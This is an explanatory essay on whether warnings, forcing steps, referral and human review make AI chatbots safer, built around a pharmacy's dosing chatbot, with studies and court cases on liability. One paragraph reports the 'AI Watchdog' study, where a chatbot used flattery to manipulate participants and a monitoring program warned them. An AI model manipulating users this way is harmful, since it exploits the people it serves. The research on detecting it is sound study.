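The pharmacy's chatbot falls between the two cases. A wrong dose can be serious and parents rarely notice it, but checking the packet takes only a minute. A warning notice might therefore work, but the manager has to count the errors parents would still miss. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 10 wrong children's doses a week. If the notice led parents to catch 6 of them, which would be an impressive result, 4 children a week could still get the wrong dose. That is about 200 a year, so the manager shouldn't rely on the notice alone.

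### Reminders that may do harm

A warning of doubtful benefit may also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo raise this concern about chatbot reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. New York and California require some chatbots by law to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Lawmakers hoped this would make people less emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

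Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Reminding them that it is software might therefore strengthen the attachment. It might also add to the distress of a lonely person whose only support is the chatbot, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

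The argument that reminders tell people nothing new is well supported. It fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that nearly everyone in their experiment knew they had been talking to an AI. The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker, because it comes mostly from research on how people feel about chatbots, not from trials that compared users with and without reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders, and don't propose abolishing them. Until that research is done, a reminder in the middle of a conversation about loneliness seems riskier than one at the start of a conversation about train times.

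### Making people think first

One alternative to a warning is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, automatic judgement.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

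| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve results overall, so those participants must have lost roughly as much on the meals the AI got right as they gained on the ones it got wrong. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, they found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

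This trade-off gets worse as AI improves. If the same people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 98% of the time, about 66% would find the right ingredient with a forcing step and 71% without one. This calculation is rough because the small difference on correct advice could be due to chance. Still, it suggests using forcing steps only for questions where the AI is often wrong or an error would be severe.

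A later trial supports the same conclusion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 70 American doctors to diagnose difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who had to answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the doctors who answered first did about 9 points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors had little to gain from resisting it. The design was meant to produce two independent opinions, but the model saw the doctors' first answers before giving its own, and the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it.

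*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings in longer conversations, where a chatbot used flattery and similar tricks to try to steer 150 people towards particular choices. Without warnings, participants followed the steering 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when a second program monitored the conversation and, at the moment of manipulation, showed a warning they could dismiss. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly lower than without warnings.

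The simple warning worked even though people didn't become better at spotting the manipulation. Four fifths of all participants never flagged any of it. Like the smokers who saw picture warnings, people changed their behaviour without showing greater understanding. But only one of the four designs worked, and each group had only about 30 people. A chatbot that manipulates people is also a different problem from one that makes unintended mistakes. The result suggests that a warning works better next to a risky answer than when it is always on the screen.

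Forcing steps have other drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. According to *AI Watchdog*, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues found in 2026 that forcing did not protect people from a biased AI when they made decisions about mental health emergencies. Asking a father to guess a dose before showing him one also makes little sense, because he has no basis for a guess and might then stick to it.

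### Cheaper checks, referral and human review

Vasconcelos and colleagues weigh the benefits of checking against the effort it takes. On this view, a person should check if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking. If one recipe in twenty would ruin a £6 dinner, a check is worth about 30p, and few people would spend five minutes on it. A forcing step makes everybody put in that effort, whether or not the answer is risky. Putting the relevant line of the leaflet beside a dose makes checking easier instead, so it suits the pharmacy better.

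The chatbot can also give people facts without telling them what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read about calls to a crisis hotline and chose between medical help and the police. A biased AI influenced their choices when it recommended what to do, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their own unbiased judgement. This works only for people whose judgement is sound, so it would help the clinicians more than a man wondering about his chest pain.

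The chatbot should refuse to reassure him and refer him to emergency services. Other referrals should also connect people to specific help. "Consult a professional" leaves a parent to find one at two in the morning, whereas a button could send her conversation directly to a duty pharmacist. But a company that refers every question will overwhelm the pharmacist and send many people elsewhere for advice that may be worse.

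Human review is expensive, so companies may want to reduce it as evidence builds up. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, physicians check the AI's actions only at first. Suppose another AI prescribed for acne without a doctor's visit. Physicians could approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it went out, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

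That limit would probably matter as much as the review, because 100 cases may not reveal rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1 case in 100, physicians would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in the first 100. If it made one in 1,000, they would have about a three-in-five chance of seeing none in the first 500. That risk wouldn't be acceptable for heart drugs, though it may be for acne cream.

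Reviewers can also be wrong. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which radiologists read scans alongside an AI. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from nearly 80% to 45% among very experienced radiologists and to about 22% among the others. A physician who approves prescriptions all day may start to do so automatically. One remedy would be to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's choice, though this works better for trained people than for the father.

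The pharmacy could stage its own review in the same way, with a pharmacist approving the first 100 children's doses before parents see them. If the chatbot gets one dose in twenty wrong, the pharmacist would expect to find about five errors, and the manager should then fix the chatbot instead of moving to the next stage. The manager should also return to full review whenever the company behind the chatbot changes the model.

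### Whether a warning protects the company

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot wrongly said that the bereavement discount could be claimed afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded about C$650 in damages because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as The Stack's *In “remarkable” court submission, Air Canada argued its chatbot is responsible* reports. The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

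That case did not involve a warning about AI errors, but two German courts have since heard the argument that users should expect such errors. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm upheld every part of a claim against a company that offers beauty treatments. The company's chatbot had called the two doctors who run the business specialists in plastic surgery, which they are not. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, the company had argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway. After a complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". The court took this as evidence that the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers.

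In the other case, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams (Landgericht München I, 2026). Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company generally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could discover that it is false. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

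Both rulings could still change. The Hamm court allowed an appeal, and So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling. The Munich judges noted that the summaries carried no sign that they might be unreliable, so a visible warning might have counted in Google's favor. But it would have done little for the publishers, who were harmed by what other people read.

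Warnings have helped companies defend lawsuits elsewhere. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai) describes a student in China who sued after a chatbot gave him or her wrong information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the provider's warnings and safeguards against invented answers showed it was not at fault, and because the student had shown no actual harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings, but also because the journalist had quickly realised that the claim was false and nobody showed that it had damaged the host.

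These cases come from different legal systems and none involves an injured patient, so they don't show what would happen to the pharmacy. They suggest that a warning helps more when the company has also tried to prevent errors and nobody has suffered much. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that companies shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by blaming faulty AI when a doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice. That seems right for a pharmacy that answers questions about its own medicines, but less obviously right for a general chatbot that someone asks about a drug, because nobody has hired it as their doctor.

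A California law from 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But as DLA Piper explains, they can still argue that the injured person was partly at fault. A pharmacy could therefore try to reduce what it owes the father by showing that he ignored its notice.

Someone suing the pharmacy could also use the same notice as evidence. "This chatbot gets about 1 in 20 children's doses wrong" shows that the manager knew about the fault and left the chatbot running. Her lawyer may well prefer "can make mistakes" because it reveals almost nothing about what she knew. Courts could remove this incentive by treating a company that knew its error rate and kept quiet more harshly than one that published it.
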